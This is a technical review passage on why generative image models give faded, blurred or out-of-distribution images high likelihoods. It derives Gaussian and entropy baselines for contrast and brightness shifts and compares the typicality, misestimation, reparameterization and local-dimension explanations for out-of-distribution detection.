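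From the sweep they inferred that the distribution has a star-shaped support. A region is star-shaped if it contains a centre from which a straight line to any other point stays inside the region. Contrast scaling follows exactly such a line, because

x′ = ax + (1 − a)c

is a weighted average of the image x and a uniform image of brightness c. If probability never drops along the way from x to c, any two photographs are connected by a path of high probability: fade the first to grey, then bring up the second. "Support" is a loose term here, since the network gives every possible image some probability. The claim concerns the region where the probability is high.

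When Guth and colleagues blended two photographs directly, however, the log-probability of images with medium or high probability dropped sharply as soon as a little of the second image appeared in the first. The blend looks like a double exposure, with the edges of both scenes. Blending raised the probability slightly only for densely textured, improbable images, because the mixture is another dense texture with somewhat lower contrast. Averaging two unrelated pictures usually lowers contrast as well, so the network responds to more than contrast. It may be responding to the extra edges, which are also low-level, so the drop is not evidence that it recognises a double exposure as an impossible scene.

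A second low-level property that contrast scaling leaves alone is sparsity, the extent to which a few strong edges account for most of an image's detail. Guth and colleagues split each image into components at several scales (wavelet coefficients) and computed

participation ratio = (sum of absolute values)² / (d × sum of squares)

where d is the number of coefficients. Sparse images have low ratios and tend to have high probabilities, and the ratio accounts for a significant part of the variation in log-probability. Multiplying every coefficient by a leaves it unchanged. Two images with equal contrast can therefore get very different scores, and a contrast sweep would give no hint of the reason.

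Part of the measured contrast response may come from the design of the network. It computes its energy as

U(y, t) = ½ ⟨y, s(y, t)⟩

where s is a denoising network whose output roughly doubles when its input doubles. Doubling every pixel value therefore roughly quadruples the energy, before the program adds the normalizing constant. Along the line b = 0, where a scales the image about black, the energy must follow something close to a parabola. Training determines how steep the parabola is and whether it opens upward or downward, but not its general shape. The curves at b = ½ are better evidence, because the points on them do not lie on a line through black and the design does not fix their shape in this way.

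Heavily faded photographs are also probably rare in the training data, which Guth and colleagues augmented only with mirrored copies. The energies at the low-contrast end of the sweep may therefore be unreliable, and could reflect the network's extrapolation as much as anything it learned from photographs. A tester could check this by repeating the sweep with a network of a different design, or by retraining with randomly faded photographs included. But retraining this way would change the distribution the network learns, so it would test something slightly different.

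### Contrast among other distortions

In 2026, Fukiage ran a broader control with CSIQ, a benchmark of photographs distorted to different degrees, with human ratings of how bad each one looks. Its six kinds of distortion are white noise, pink noise (which is stronger at coarse scales), blur, JPEG compression, JPEG 2000 compression and contrast reduction. Fukiage tested five models that generate pixels directly: three sizes of JiT, which was trained only on ImageNet, and the text-to-image models PixelGen and HiDream-O1-Image. Fukiage subtracted the original photograph's denoising loss from that of each distorted version, then correlated the differences with the human ratings separately for each kind of distortion.

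For both kinds of noise, the loss rose as perceived quality fell. For blur, contrast reduction and both kinds of compression, the loss tended to fall as perceived quality fell. Fukiage attributes this to the denoising objective, which penalizes fine, irregular detail and favours smooth images. JPEG compression adds visible block edges that no camera produces, but it also removes fine texture, and removing the texture evidently lowers the loss more than the block edges raise it.

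Reducing contrast also lowers a denoiser's error for a mechanical reason. At high noise levels, the denoiser can recover little of the image, so its best estimate is close to an average picture, which is a vague grey. Its error is then roughly the squared distance between the image and that grey. Halving the contrast halves this distance and cuts the error to about a quarter, whatever the image shows.

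An averaged denoising loss is not a likelihood, so the reversal could come from the choice of score. An earlier experiment by Karczewski and colleagues makes that unlikely for blur. They estimated the likelihood of 192 face photographs under a diffusion model at seven blur strengths, including none. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by PNG file size. The correlation is probably weaker among ordinary photographs, because most of these images were blurred copies that covered an unusually wide range of file sizes.

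The contrast effect has persisted from a small flow in 2018 to large pixel-space diffusion models in 2026, despite better training. It appears with exact likelihoods, a learned energy and denoising losses, so no single architecture or estimator can be responsible for it.

These experiments don't establish whether the effect is the right size. Nalisnick and colleagues and Guth and colleagues showed the direction of the shift but didn't compare it with what a correct model would assign, and the CSIQ correlations have no units. A correct model should also respond more to contrast than to brightness, because lowering contrast squeezes a set of images into a smaller volume and shifting brightness does not. The experiments also don't show that the models ignore content, since a faded photograph of a dog still contains the dog. Fukiage therefore based the main experiments on rearranged faces and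 shadows, which change low-level statistics much less.

### Image probability and human sensitivity

Human vision also depends on low-level statistics. The same faint noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel, an effect known as masking. A probability score that is high for skies and low for gravel may therefore contain information about what people notice.

Hepburn and colleagues tested this with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10. They made ten noisy copies of each of the 48,046 photographs, all with noise of the same strength, about 2% of the pixel range. Five perceptual metrics, programs that estimate how different two images look to a person, then measured the distance between each copy and its original. Dividing that distance by the plain pixel distance gives the sensitivity:

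S = perceptual distance / pixel distance

Sensitivity was generally higher for more probable images. A quadratic formula using only the log-probability of the noisy image predicted sensitivity with an average correlation of 0.74. Adding the standard deviation of the original image, a measure of its contrast, raised the correlation to 0.77. The small gain suggests that the log-probability already contains most of the information about sensitivity that contrast provides.

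The metrics only approximate human vision, so the group also ran an experiment with six people. Each person saw two photographs at a time, each beside its noisy copy, and chose the photograph that looked more like its copy. They did this for all 435 pairings of 30 examples. One observer's results had a correlation of 0.92 with the combined results of the other five. The perceptual metrics had correlations between 0.7 and 0.8 with the human results, and the two formulas based on image probability had similar correlations. PixelCNN++ was not trained on human judgments, although the few coefficients in the formulas were fitted to the metrics.

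The match was weaker for artificial patterns. People's response to brightness levels off in bright light, but the response predicted from probability kept rising linearly. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, at about three cycles per degree of the visual field, but the sensitivity predicted by the formulas peaked at one cycle per degree, the widest stripes tested. Hepburn and colleagues suspect that a model trained on natural photographs is unreliable for such patterns.

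These results are compatible with the failure on CSIQ because the two tests use probability to predict different things. CSIQ tests whether a drop in probability indicates a drop in quality, and for fading and blurring it does not. The noise experiment tests whether an image's probability predicts how visible a small disturbance to it will be. Sensitivity to low-level statistics helps with that prediction, so it is not in itself a fault in a generative model.

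More recent work extracts a measure of visible difference from the model itself. Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, trained a denoiser on ImageNet and used it to compare images x₁ and x₂ as follows:

distance² = ∫ average of ‖∇log p_γ(γx₁ + w) − ∇log p_γ(γx₂ + w)‖² dγ

Here γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, w is random noise added equally to both images, and p_γ is the density of images with that much noise. The formula compares the directions in which the two noisy images would become more probable and adds up the differences over all noise levels. The measure used no human ratings in its training, but it predicted people's similarity judgments at least as well as leading metrics trained on such ratings.

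Hepburn and colleagues found that the gradient of the log-probability was of little use for predicting sensitivity. They tried its length at the original and at the noisy copy, and its component along the added noise. Ohayon and colleagues instead use the change in the gradient between two images, at many noise levels. They rejected a simpler measure, the squared difference in log-probability, because it depends only on the two values and not on the shape of the distribution around each image. Two very different pictures can have the same log-probability, and their distance would then be zero. Under the gradient measure, the distance is zero only if the images are identical, so a faded photograph can be more probable than its original and still register as a visible change.

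## Calculating the shift expected from a correct model

To judge whether a measured contrast effect is the right size, a tester needs to know how far a correct model's score would move. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so it is easiest to start with artificial images drawn from a distribution the tester has chosen.

### Lowering contrast when the true distribution is Gaussian

Suppose the images have D = 3,072 values each, like CIFAR-10, and come from a multivariate Gaussian with mean image μ and covariance matrix Σ. The correct model is that same Gaussian:

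log p(x) = −½m² − ½ log det(2πΣ), where m² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here m is the whitened length of the image, its distance from the mean measured in standard deviations along each independent direction of variation. For images drawn from the Gaussian, m² is the sum of D = 3,072 squared standard normal variables, so its mean is D and its standard deviation is √(2D), about 78.

Scaling contrast about the mean image by a factor a multiplies m² by a². The average log-likelihood therefore changes by

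D(1 − a²)/2

The covariance has dropped out, so the result is the same for white noise as for smooth, photograph-like images.

| a | Change in average log-likelihood (nats) | Change in bits per dimension | Average m², relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1,536 | −0.72 | 39 standard deviations below |
| 0.5 | +1,152 | −0.54 | 29 below |
| 0.8 | +553 | −0.26 | 14 below |
| 0.95 | +150 | −0.07 | 4 below |
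| 1.25 | −864 | +0.41 | 22 above |

At a = 0.8, a model that is perfect by construction assigns the faded images a log-likelihood that is on average 553 nats higher than that of the originals. The gain is about the same for nearly every image, with a standard deviation of only 14 nats.

Yet the Gaussian almost never produces such images. The chance of drawing one with an m² as low as the faded average is less than 1 in 10⁵⁷. The density is higher by a factor of e⁵⁵³, but shrinking 3,072 dimensions to 80% of their size reduces the volume by a factor of e⁶⁸⁵, which more than offsets the higher density. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give the extreme case of a = 0, where the mean image has a higher density than nearly all samples, but the samples lie in a thin shell far from it. Researchers disagree about how much of the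 behaviour of real models this explains.

The two groups of images could overlap a lot despite the average shift. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, derive a bound on that overlap from the mean and variance of the difference. For the Gaussian at a = 0.8, the bound implies that a random faded image scores higher than a random original at least 99.3% of the time. The perfect model would therefore have an AUROC below 0.01 as a detector of faded images.

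### Shifting brightness

Adding b to every pixel value moves the image in a single direction. If uniform brightness is one of the Gaussian's independent directions, the average log-likelihood changes by

−b²/(2s²)

where s is the standard deviation of mean brightness across images. If it is not, the average cost is larger than this, never smaller.

The condition holds approximately for image sets whose statistics are the same everywhere in the frame. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) explains that the independent directions of such a set are waves of different spatial frequencies. Uniform brightness is the wave with a frequency of zero.

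A shift of one standard deviation (b = s) lowers the log-likelihood of the entire image by half a nat on average, or about 0.0002 bits per dimension. Lowering the contrast to 0.8 has an effect about 1,100 times as large. With b = s, brightening raises the likelihood of about three in ten images, because it moves dark images closer to the average.

In photographs, s is large because low frequencies carry most of the variation. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) reports that the direction separating dark images from bright ones accounted for about 24% of the variance in one set of object photographs shrunk to 40×40 pixels. If the variance were split evenly among all 4,800 directions, each would account for 0.02%. If the share in CIFAR-10 is also 24%, s is about 31 grey levels out of 255. Brightening a photograph by that much is obvious to a viewer and lowers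 its log-likelihood by half a nat.

The effects are just as unequal when both alterations change the pixels by the same amount. Scaling the contrast of CIFAR-10 images by 0.8 changes a typical pixel value by about 13 levels and raises the log-likelihood under a Gaussian by 553 nats. Brightening every pixel by 13 levels lowers it by 0.08 nats. Contrast scaling moves the image along all 3,072 directions, each of which contributes (1 − a²)/2, or 0.18 nats for a = 0.8, while a brightness shift moves it along only one, in which images already vary a lot.

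A model that captures only means and covariances would therefore respond strongly to contrast and hardly at all to brightness, as the energy network of Guth and colleagues did. This pattern is not evidence for or against the network also recognising objects.

### How well a Gaussian stands in for photographs

Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect SVHN house numbers. The AUROC was 0.02, so the SVHN image got the higher likelihood in about 98% of SVHN and CIFAR-10 image pairs. The deep autoregressive model PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 0.16. Means and covariances are therefore enough to reproduce the ordering reported in 2018.

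In all six dataset pairings that Wang and colleagues tried, the deep autoregressive model had a higher AUROC than the Gaussian, so it had evidently learned something beyond covariances. These comparisons don't show whether that was texture or objects.

Diffusion models also behave partly like Gaussians. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that at high noise levels, the gradients that real networks compute are mostly those of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data. Networks also learn this part early in training. A tester who uses a denoising loss can therefore calculate a baseline for each noise level. With noise of variance t, along a direction in which the images have variance λ, scaling the contrast by a reduces a Gaussian denoiser's average squared error by

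(1 − a²) λt² / (λ + t)²

Adding this up over all directions, dividing by 2t² and integrating over t gives D(1 − a²)/2 again.

A Gaussian model overstates how unusual a faded photograph is. Gaussian samples all have nearly the same log-likelihood, because random differences in thousands of directions average out. For 64×64 greyscale images, the standard deviation would be 0.05 decibels per dimension. By contrast, Guth and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of ImageNet test images span 34.4 decibels per dimension. The gain at a = 0.8 is only about 0.8 decibels, so although a Gaussian sample faded by that amount is 14 standard deviations from normal, an equally faded photograph would not stand out from other photographs by its likelihood alone.

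### Scaling a whole dataset

A second baseline works for any distribution. Suppose someone lowers the contrast of every training image, y = ax + c, and trains a new, perfect model on the result. Fading squeezes each of the D dimensions by a factor of a, so the density has to rise by a factor of 1/aᴰ for the total probability to stay at one:

log q(y) = log p(x) + D log(1/a)

At a = 0.8 every image gains 685 nats, or 0.32 bits per dimension. In general, density rises wherever a transformation brings points closer together, even with a perfect model (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*).

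Halving the contrast leaves about half as many grey levels, so a compressor built for the faded images needs about one bit fewer per colour value. The formula gives a reduction of exactly one bit at a = 0.5.

Most tests don't retrain the model. They give faded images to a model trained on the originals, which in the Gaussian case gained only 0.26 bits. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition connects the two figures. For any dataset Q and model p,

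average of log p over Q = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p)

Fading lowers the entropy by D log(1/a), which pushes the score up. But the faded images no longer match the distribution the model learned, and the KL term charges for this. If P is the original distribution and Q the faded one, the average shift under a correct model is

D log(1/a) − KL(Q‖P)

For the Gaussian, this is 685 − 132 = 553 nats. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average gain under a correct model of any dataset is at most D log(1/a).

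How close photographs come to this ceiling depends on how common faded versions of them are. For a single image, the shift under a correct model is

D log(1/a) + log(h_faded / h_original)

where h is the density of each contrast level, on a logarithmic scale, among images with the same pattern. Rarity costs surprisingly little. If the faded level is a thousand times rarer than the original, the second term is −7 nats, or 0.003 bits per dimension. Haze and flat lighting regularly produce low-contrast photographs, which suggests a correct shift near 0.32 bits at a = 0.8. On the other hand, software that fades a photograph also fades its sensor noise, which haze does not do. Such images could be much rarer than hazy ones, and the correct shift correspondingly smaller.

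There is no matching lower limit. If every image in a collection contains some pure white, faded versions of those images never occur in the collection, and a perfect model would give them a density of zero.

Linear scaling adds the same amount to every image's score, so a retrained model ranks the images as before. Le Lan and Dinh show that other invertible changes can rearrange the ranking completely. For example, a gamma curve that squares pixel values between 0 and 1 moves values near 0.25 closer together, so each gains one bit, and spreads out values near 1, so each loses one bit. Re-encoding a dataset this way could change the difference in score between a dark and a bright image by nearly 2 bits per dimension, though both versions contain the same pictures. A baseline is therefore valid only for the encoding used to calculate it.

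### The second-order analysis of house numbers

The approximation behind the graying experiment was an attempt to calculate such a baseline for two different datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues expanded the model's log-density around a point x₀ and kept terms up to the second order. The result is the variance term given with that experiment, plus

gᵀ(μ_SVHN − μ_CIFAR)

where g is the gradient of the log-density at x₀ and each μ is a dataset's mean image. Assuming equal means removes this extra term. For the version of Glow with a constant volume term, the variance term simplifies to

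(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / (2σ²)

Each of the three numbers is the amount by which CIFAR-10's summed variance exceeds SVHN's in one colour channel. Each α depends on the learned weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian that the flow maps images to. No choice of weights makes the sum negative, which is why the group says SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

The formula also fits some results outside this pair. ImageNet has a higher variance than SVHN or CIFAR-10, and a Glow model trained on ImageNet gave both higher likelihoods than ImageNet itself. The formula would explain why averaging five models made no difference, since the sign doesn't depend on the weights.

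The formula predicts only the sign of the gap because it leaves the α values free. The Gaussian calculation gives an expected size. Scaling CIFAR-10's contrast by 0.91, which matches SVHN's total variance, raises the log-likelihood by 0.13 bits per dimension under a Gaussian and by at most 0.14 under any correct model. That is about an eighth of the 1.075 measured in an ordinary Glow.

The assumption of equal means is probably the least harmful. The two mean images differ by up to 38 grey levels at some positions, but if the difference is a smooth change in brightness, it has very little effect, as the brightness calculation shows.

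Assuming a constant volume term is a bigger problem, because ordinary Glow layers stretch some images more than others. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under an ordinary Glow. That ranking correlated at 0.9975 with the ranking by the volume term alone, but at only 0.588 with the ranking by log p(z). The analysis therefore leaves out the term that determines the ranking in the standard model. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, similarly object that both terms differ considerably between datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledged that their result does not apply to flows with scaling layers.

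For flows in general, pixel variances also don't determine which dataset gets the higher likelihood. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained flows explicitly to tell two datasets apart, and these flows gave one a high likelihood and the other a low one. Ordinary training doesn't lead flows to that solution.

Each layer of a constant-volume flow shifts half of the values by an amount that a neural network computes from the other half. Even for these flows, the claim that the weights don't matter depends on ignoring how this shift changes with the image. Unless x₀ happens to map to the centre of the Gaussian, including that change can make the second derivatives positive, so the predicted sign is no longer guaranteed.

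The derivation also treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, which amounts to ignoring every correlation between neighbouring pixels. An experiment by Lu and colleagues exposes this weakness. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN so faint that its pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The variance formula predicts almost no change. In fact the noisy house numbers fell below CIFAR-10 in likelihood. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the small rise in pixel variance implies that this is its standard deviation, about 1.6 grey levels.)

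The experiment by Lu and colleagues rules out a second-order expansion around the mean that uses only pixel variances. They conclude that any second-order expansion around the mean is too coarse, but one with full covariances would predict a large drop. Under a Gaussian, noise of variance t lowers the expected log-likelihood by t/(2λ) nats along a direction in which the images have variance λ. This is 2 nats per direction where the standard deviation of the images is half that of the noise. Smooth images hardly vary along the many directions that correspond to fine detail.

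An entropy calculation gives the same answer without assuming a Gaussian model. Noise of this strength has an entropy of 2.76 bits per colour value, so no model could average fewer bits than that on the noisy house-number images. Glow averaged only 2.389 bits on the clean ones.

### Comparing a measured shift with its baseline

A shift is evidence about what a model has learned only when it is compared with a calculated baseline. For several common alterations, the entropy argument gives the highest average shift a correct model can show on images like those it was trained on. In this table, positive numbers mean that the altered images are more probable than the originals.

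| Alteration | Highest average shift (bits per dimension) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling contrast by a | log₂(1/a) | +0.32 at a = 0.8 |
| Shifting brightness, without clipping | 0 | 0 |
| Mirroring, or flipping a part in place | 0 | 0 |
| Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ | −½ log₂(1 + 2πeσ²/2²ʰ) | −0.36 or lower for CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 grey level |

The last row follows from a bound Kim and Yoon proved for noisy images. Here h is the entropy of the original images in bits per dimension, with pixel values measured in grey levels. The example uses h = 2.37, the best compression figure for CIFAR-10. A lower entropy would make the drop larger.

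If a model's average shift exceeds the ceiling, the model is wrong, and its divergence from the training distribution, KL(P‖p), is at least as large as the excess. For example, a model is wrong if its average likelihood rises at all when every photograph gets brighter. Rounding changes the contrast ceiling slightly. At a = 0.8, it becomes about 0.40 bits if neighbouring pixel values are equally common.

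For shifts below the ceiling, the useful comparison is with the shift of a Gaussian fitted to the same training images and scored on the same altered pairs. If the two shifts are equal, the test has not distinguished the model from one that captures only covariances. If they differ, the model has learned something else about images, though not necessarily anything about what they depict.

A large shift proves little unless it is compared with the shift expected from a correct model. In 2018, Glow's score for a constant grey image was 2.88 bits per dimension better than for a typical photograph, four times the 0.72 that a Gaussian gains at a = 0. This doesn't prove that Glow is wrong, because there is no upper limit on a correct model's gain at a = 0. A measurement at half contrast would be more useful, since an average gain clearly above one bit per dimension would prove the model wrong.

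## Deciding whether a high likelihood for altered images is a model error

If an alteration raises a model's average likelihood above the ceiling for a correct model, the model is wrong. A smaller rise could be a model error or a true property of photographs. Researchers have debated which since 2018, mostly using images of house numbers as the example, and have offered four explanations: typical sets, misestimation, parameterization and local dimension. All four also apply to faded photographs.

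### Typical likelihoods

In high-dimensional spaces, a region of high density can have so little volume that samples almost never fall in it, as happens around the mean of a Gaussian. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that images of house numbers lie in such a region for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, which never generated anything resembling one. Similarly, a model trained on FashionMNIST never generated an all-black image, although that image had the highest density of any they tried.

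They concluded that a detector should ask whether a likelihood is typical, not whether it is high. For a batch of M images, their test computes

ε = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − H |

where H is the model's entropy, estimated by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. To set a threshold, the program draws many batches of M held-out images from the training source and finds the value that 99% of them stay below. It flags any batch above this value, whether the likelihood is too low or too high.

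With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average likelihood did about as well, at 44% and 100%. The test's success therefore shows only that the two averages differ, which could happen whether or not the model is correct. The test fails when the averages coincide. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, it flagged just 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters.

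Newer models also have high-density regions that they never sample. Karczewski and colleagues steered diffusion models toward images of high density. This produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry photographs, depending on the noise level at which the steering began. These images almost always had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, although ordinary sampling never produced them and the training data contained no cartoons.

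Typicality remains in use. *SCOPED* (2025) applies it to single images with diffusion models and justifies this with the Gaussian shell. *LACToS* (2026) describes it as more effective than likelihood for detecting out-of-distribution images.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, typical long sequences of flips have about 75% heads, so they exclude the single most probable sequence, all heads. But replacing one typical sequence with all heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. If a set qualifies by being small and containing nearly all the probability, the new set qualifies better, and it counts all heads as normal.

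### Errors where the model never samples

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to misestimation. They think it reasonable to assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers. The correct density for a house number would then be zero, and any positive value would be an error. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

An otherwise excellent model can make this kind of error. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 0.01% of the probability to 100 foreign images from outside that set. Each foreign image then has a slightly higher probability than each genuine one. Yet only one in 10,000 of the model's samples is foreign, and the average negative log-likelihood of genuine images rises from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, a change that would hardly show on a benchmark.

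For house numbers, the misplaced probability could be far smaller. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 1,020 more bits per house number than the Glow trained on SVHN. A mixture that used the SVHN model with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰⁷, would give house numbers the same average score as the CIFAR-10 model does. In practice it would never generate a house number, and its likelihood for photographs would be unaffected, so maximum-likelihood training would put almost no pressure on the model to remove the error.

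The conclusion that Glow's likelihood for house numbers is too high depends heavily on the assumption that their true probability is exactly zero. Suppose that one in a billion images from the source of CIFAR-10 were a cropped house number like those in SVHN. By the same arithmetic, a correct model would need at most 30 more bits per house number than an SVHN model, so it would average at most 2.07 bits per dimension on them. Glow averages 2.389, so its likelihood would be too low.

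Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ with an added penalty for assigning high likelihood to out-of-distribution images. The penalty lowered those likelihoods without lowering the likelihood of images from the training distribution. Two models can therefore fit the training distribution equally well but assign very different likelihoods to out-of-distribution images.

Two findings from Lu and colleagues are evidence against misestimation as the full explanation. Autoregressive models, flows and diffusion models often agree on which CIFAR-10 test images are most probable, and those images tend to have smooth backgrounds and little fine detail. These images belong to the distribution, so their true density isn't zero.

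In the second finding, from Kamkari, Ross and colleagues' *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. The flow defines the distribution its samples come from, so this ordering can arise without estimation error. This doesn't show that the true distribution of clothing images has the same property.

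### Why no detector works against everything

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on detectors that reduce a single image to one number. For any such detector, even one that uses the exact true distribution P, there is another distribution Q that it can distinguish from P no better than chance. The proof constructs Q by redistributing probability among images with the same detector value.

In their two-dimensional example, P is a round Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving each sample to a diagonal line, at the same distance from the centre, produces an obviously different distribution but leaves each sample's density under P unchanged. Neither a likelihood test nor a typicality test can detect the change, because both use only the likelihood.

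A useful detector needs assumptions about which other distributions matter. A perturbation test has an advantage because the tester chooses the alteration and can compare each altered image with its original.

A detector's accuracy is also a poor guide to the accuracy of its model. Zhang and colleagues treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The second model had a worse average score on new samples (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the first) but separated them better from celebrity faces (an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96).

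### Separating texture from meaning

Wang and colleagues argued in 2020 that a failed likelihood test need not mean a miscalibrated model. A plain Gaussian fails in the same way, and a different test can succeed with the same model. Their "white noise" test uses the model to predict each colour value from the preceding ones, subtracts the prediction, and divides the remainder by its usual size. For images from the training distribution, these remainders should be uncorrelated. In unfamiliar images, some structure is left over. The test measures it with

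Q = d × Σ ρₗ²

where d is the number of colour values and ρₗ is the correlation between remainders l positions apart. Only vertical offsets within the image count.

Replacing the likelihood with this test raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.16 to 0.83 for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.02 to 0.95 for the Gaussian. Both models therefore contained the information needed to recognise house numbers as foreign, even though the Gaussian represents only pixel means and covariances. Wang and colleagues concluded that the standard benchmarks mostly measure low-level differences and provide little evidence of whether a model has learned what images show.

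They then built comparisons with smaller low-level differences. In the first, they trained on CIFAR-10 and took the foreign images from a subset of CIFAR-100 that excluded vehicles and all animals except insects. Both datasets come from the same larger collection, which reduces differences in processing.

The other three comparisons used images from BigGAN, a generator that takes an object class as input. The group made hybrid images for training by setting the input halfway between two classes, and used ordinary pictures of either class as the foreign images. They chose the classes by hand so that the backgrounds would be similar. The table shows AUROC, where values above 0.5 mean that the score tends to identify the foreign images correctly.

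| Foreign images | Score | Gaussian | PixelCNN++ | VAE with a 64-number code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 subset | Likelihood | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 subset | White noise test | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Sea snake, electric ray | Likelihood | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Bus, vending machine | Likelihood | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Elephant, magpie | Likelihood | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

PixelCNN++ did no better than the Gaussian on the CIFAR-100 subset, and its likelihood results on the BigGAN images were all within 0.03 of the Gaussian's. There is therefore no evidence here that its likelihoods are sensitive to objects.

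For the CIFAR-100 subset, the VAE's likelihood was useless, but the white noise test reached 0.84 when applied to the residual after subtracting the VAE's reconstruction. The model evidently contained information about the difference that did not show in its total likelihood, as the semantic reading predicts. On two of the BigGAN comparisons, the VAE's likelihood itself did much better than the Gaussian's.

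These results still don't prove that the VAE recognises objects. Elephant skin and magpie feathers differ in texture as well as in meaning, and a Gaussian captures only a texture's pairwise correlations.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the correct answer. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and trained PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 of its samples. Energy-based models of this kind are known for not favouring house numbers. They made the altered images by setting half of the VAE's code to zero before decoding, which resembles fading because it moves the code toward its average.

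These images had a higher true density than ordinary samples. Both trained models also ranked them higher, but the energy-based model's scores for the two groups overlapped much more than the true scores did. A model can therefore be less accurate because it is less prone to giving simple images a high likelihood.

### Changing the coordinates

According to Le Lan and Dinh, density is a poor measure of abnormality even when the model is perfect, because it depends on how the pixel values are encoded. Their examples go far beyond a gamma curve. For any positive, continuous score s(x) that stays above some fixed positive value, they construct an invertible re-encoding whose density equals that score. It changes only one coordinate, the last:

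z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt

The new coordinate is stretched where p is larger than s, which lowers the density, and squeezed where p is smaller, which raises it. Someone could thus put a set of images in any order of density by changing a single colour value per image, without losing information.

Typicality also depends on how images are encoded. Another re-encoding makes the distribution uniform, so every image has the same density and all are typical. A re-encoding can also swap the densities of two chosen images while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

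Zhang and colleagues reply that an image with a true density of zero still has zero density after any invertible re-encoding. If house numbers never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, no change of coordinates can give them a higher density than its photographs. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data would make every density positive, and they doubt that the two datasets are completely separate. The disagreement again depends on the untestable assumption that the two distributions don't overlap.

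A stronger objection is that PixelCNN also assigns high likelihoods to images of house numbers. It models images with whole-number pixel values, and relabelling these images one for one doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't carry over directly to such models, although the choice of how finely to divide the pixel values is also arbitrary. The dependence of density on parameterization shows that density alone can't define abnormality, but it doesn't explain why so many kinds of model assign high likelihoods to plain images.

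Density ratios avoid the problem because re-encoding multiplies two models' densities at the same image by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

### Local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of how density can be high where there is almost no probability. The local dimension at an image is the number of independent directions in which the image can change without leaving the region where the model concentrates its probability. Plain images have few such directions, so the model can confine their probability to a very thin region, where even a tiny amount produces a high density.

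Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. Most samples come from a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. A small share δ comes from a thin rod, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The rod's centre is denser than the disc's whenever ε is below about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, it is ten times as dense, although only one sample in a million comes from the rod.

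This suggests a detector that accepts an image only if its likelihood and local dimension are both high enough. For a flow, the group estimated the dimension by counting the directions in which the transformation from noise to image stretches space by more than a threshold. For a diffusion model, they estimated it from the gradients at many slightly noised copies of the image. These gradients point back toward the thin region, so the directions they don't span run along it.

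| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against | Model | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Flow | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CelebA | Flow | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| CelebA | Diffusion | 0.360 | 0.648 |

The improvement for house numbers is large and supports the explanation. However, the figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires examples of the foreign images. The estimator for diffusion models also gives dimensions very different from those given by older methods. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that their detector works anyway because it needs only the ranking of the dimensions.

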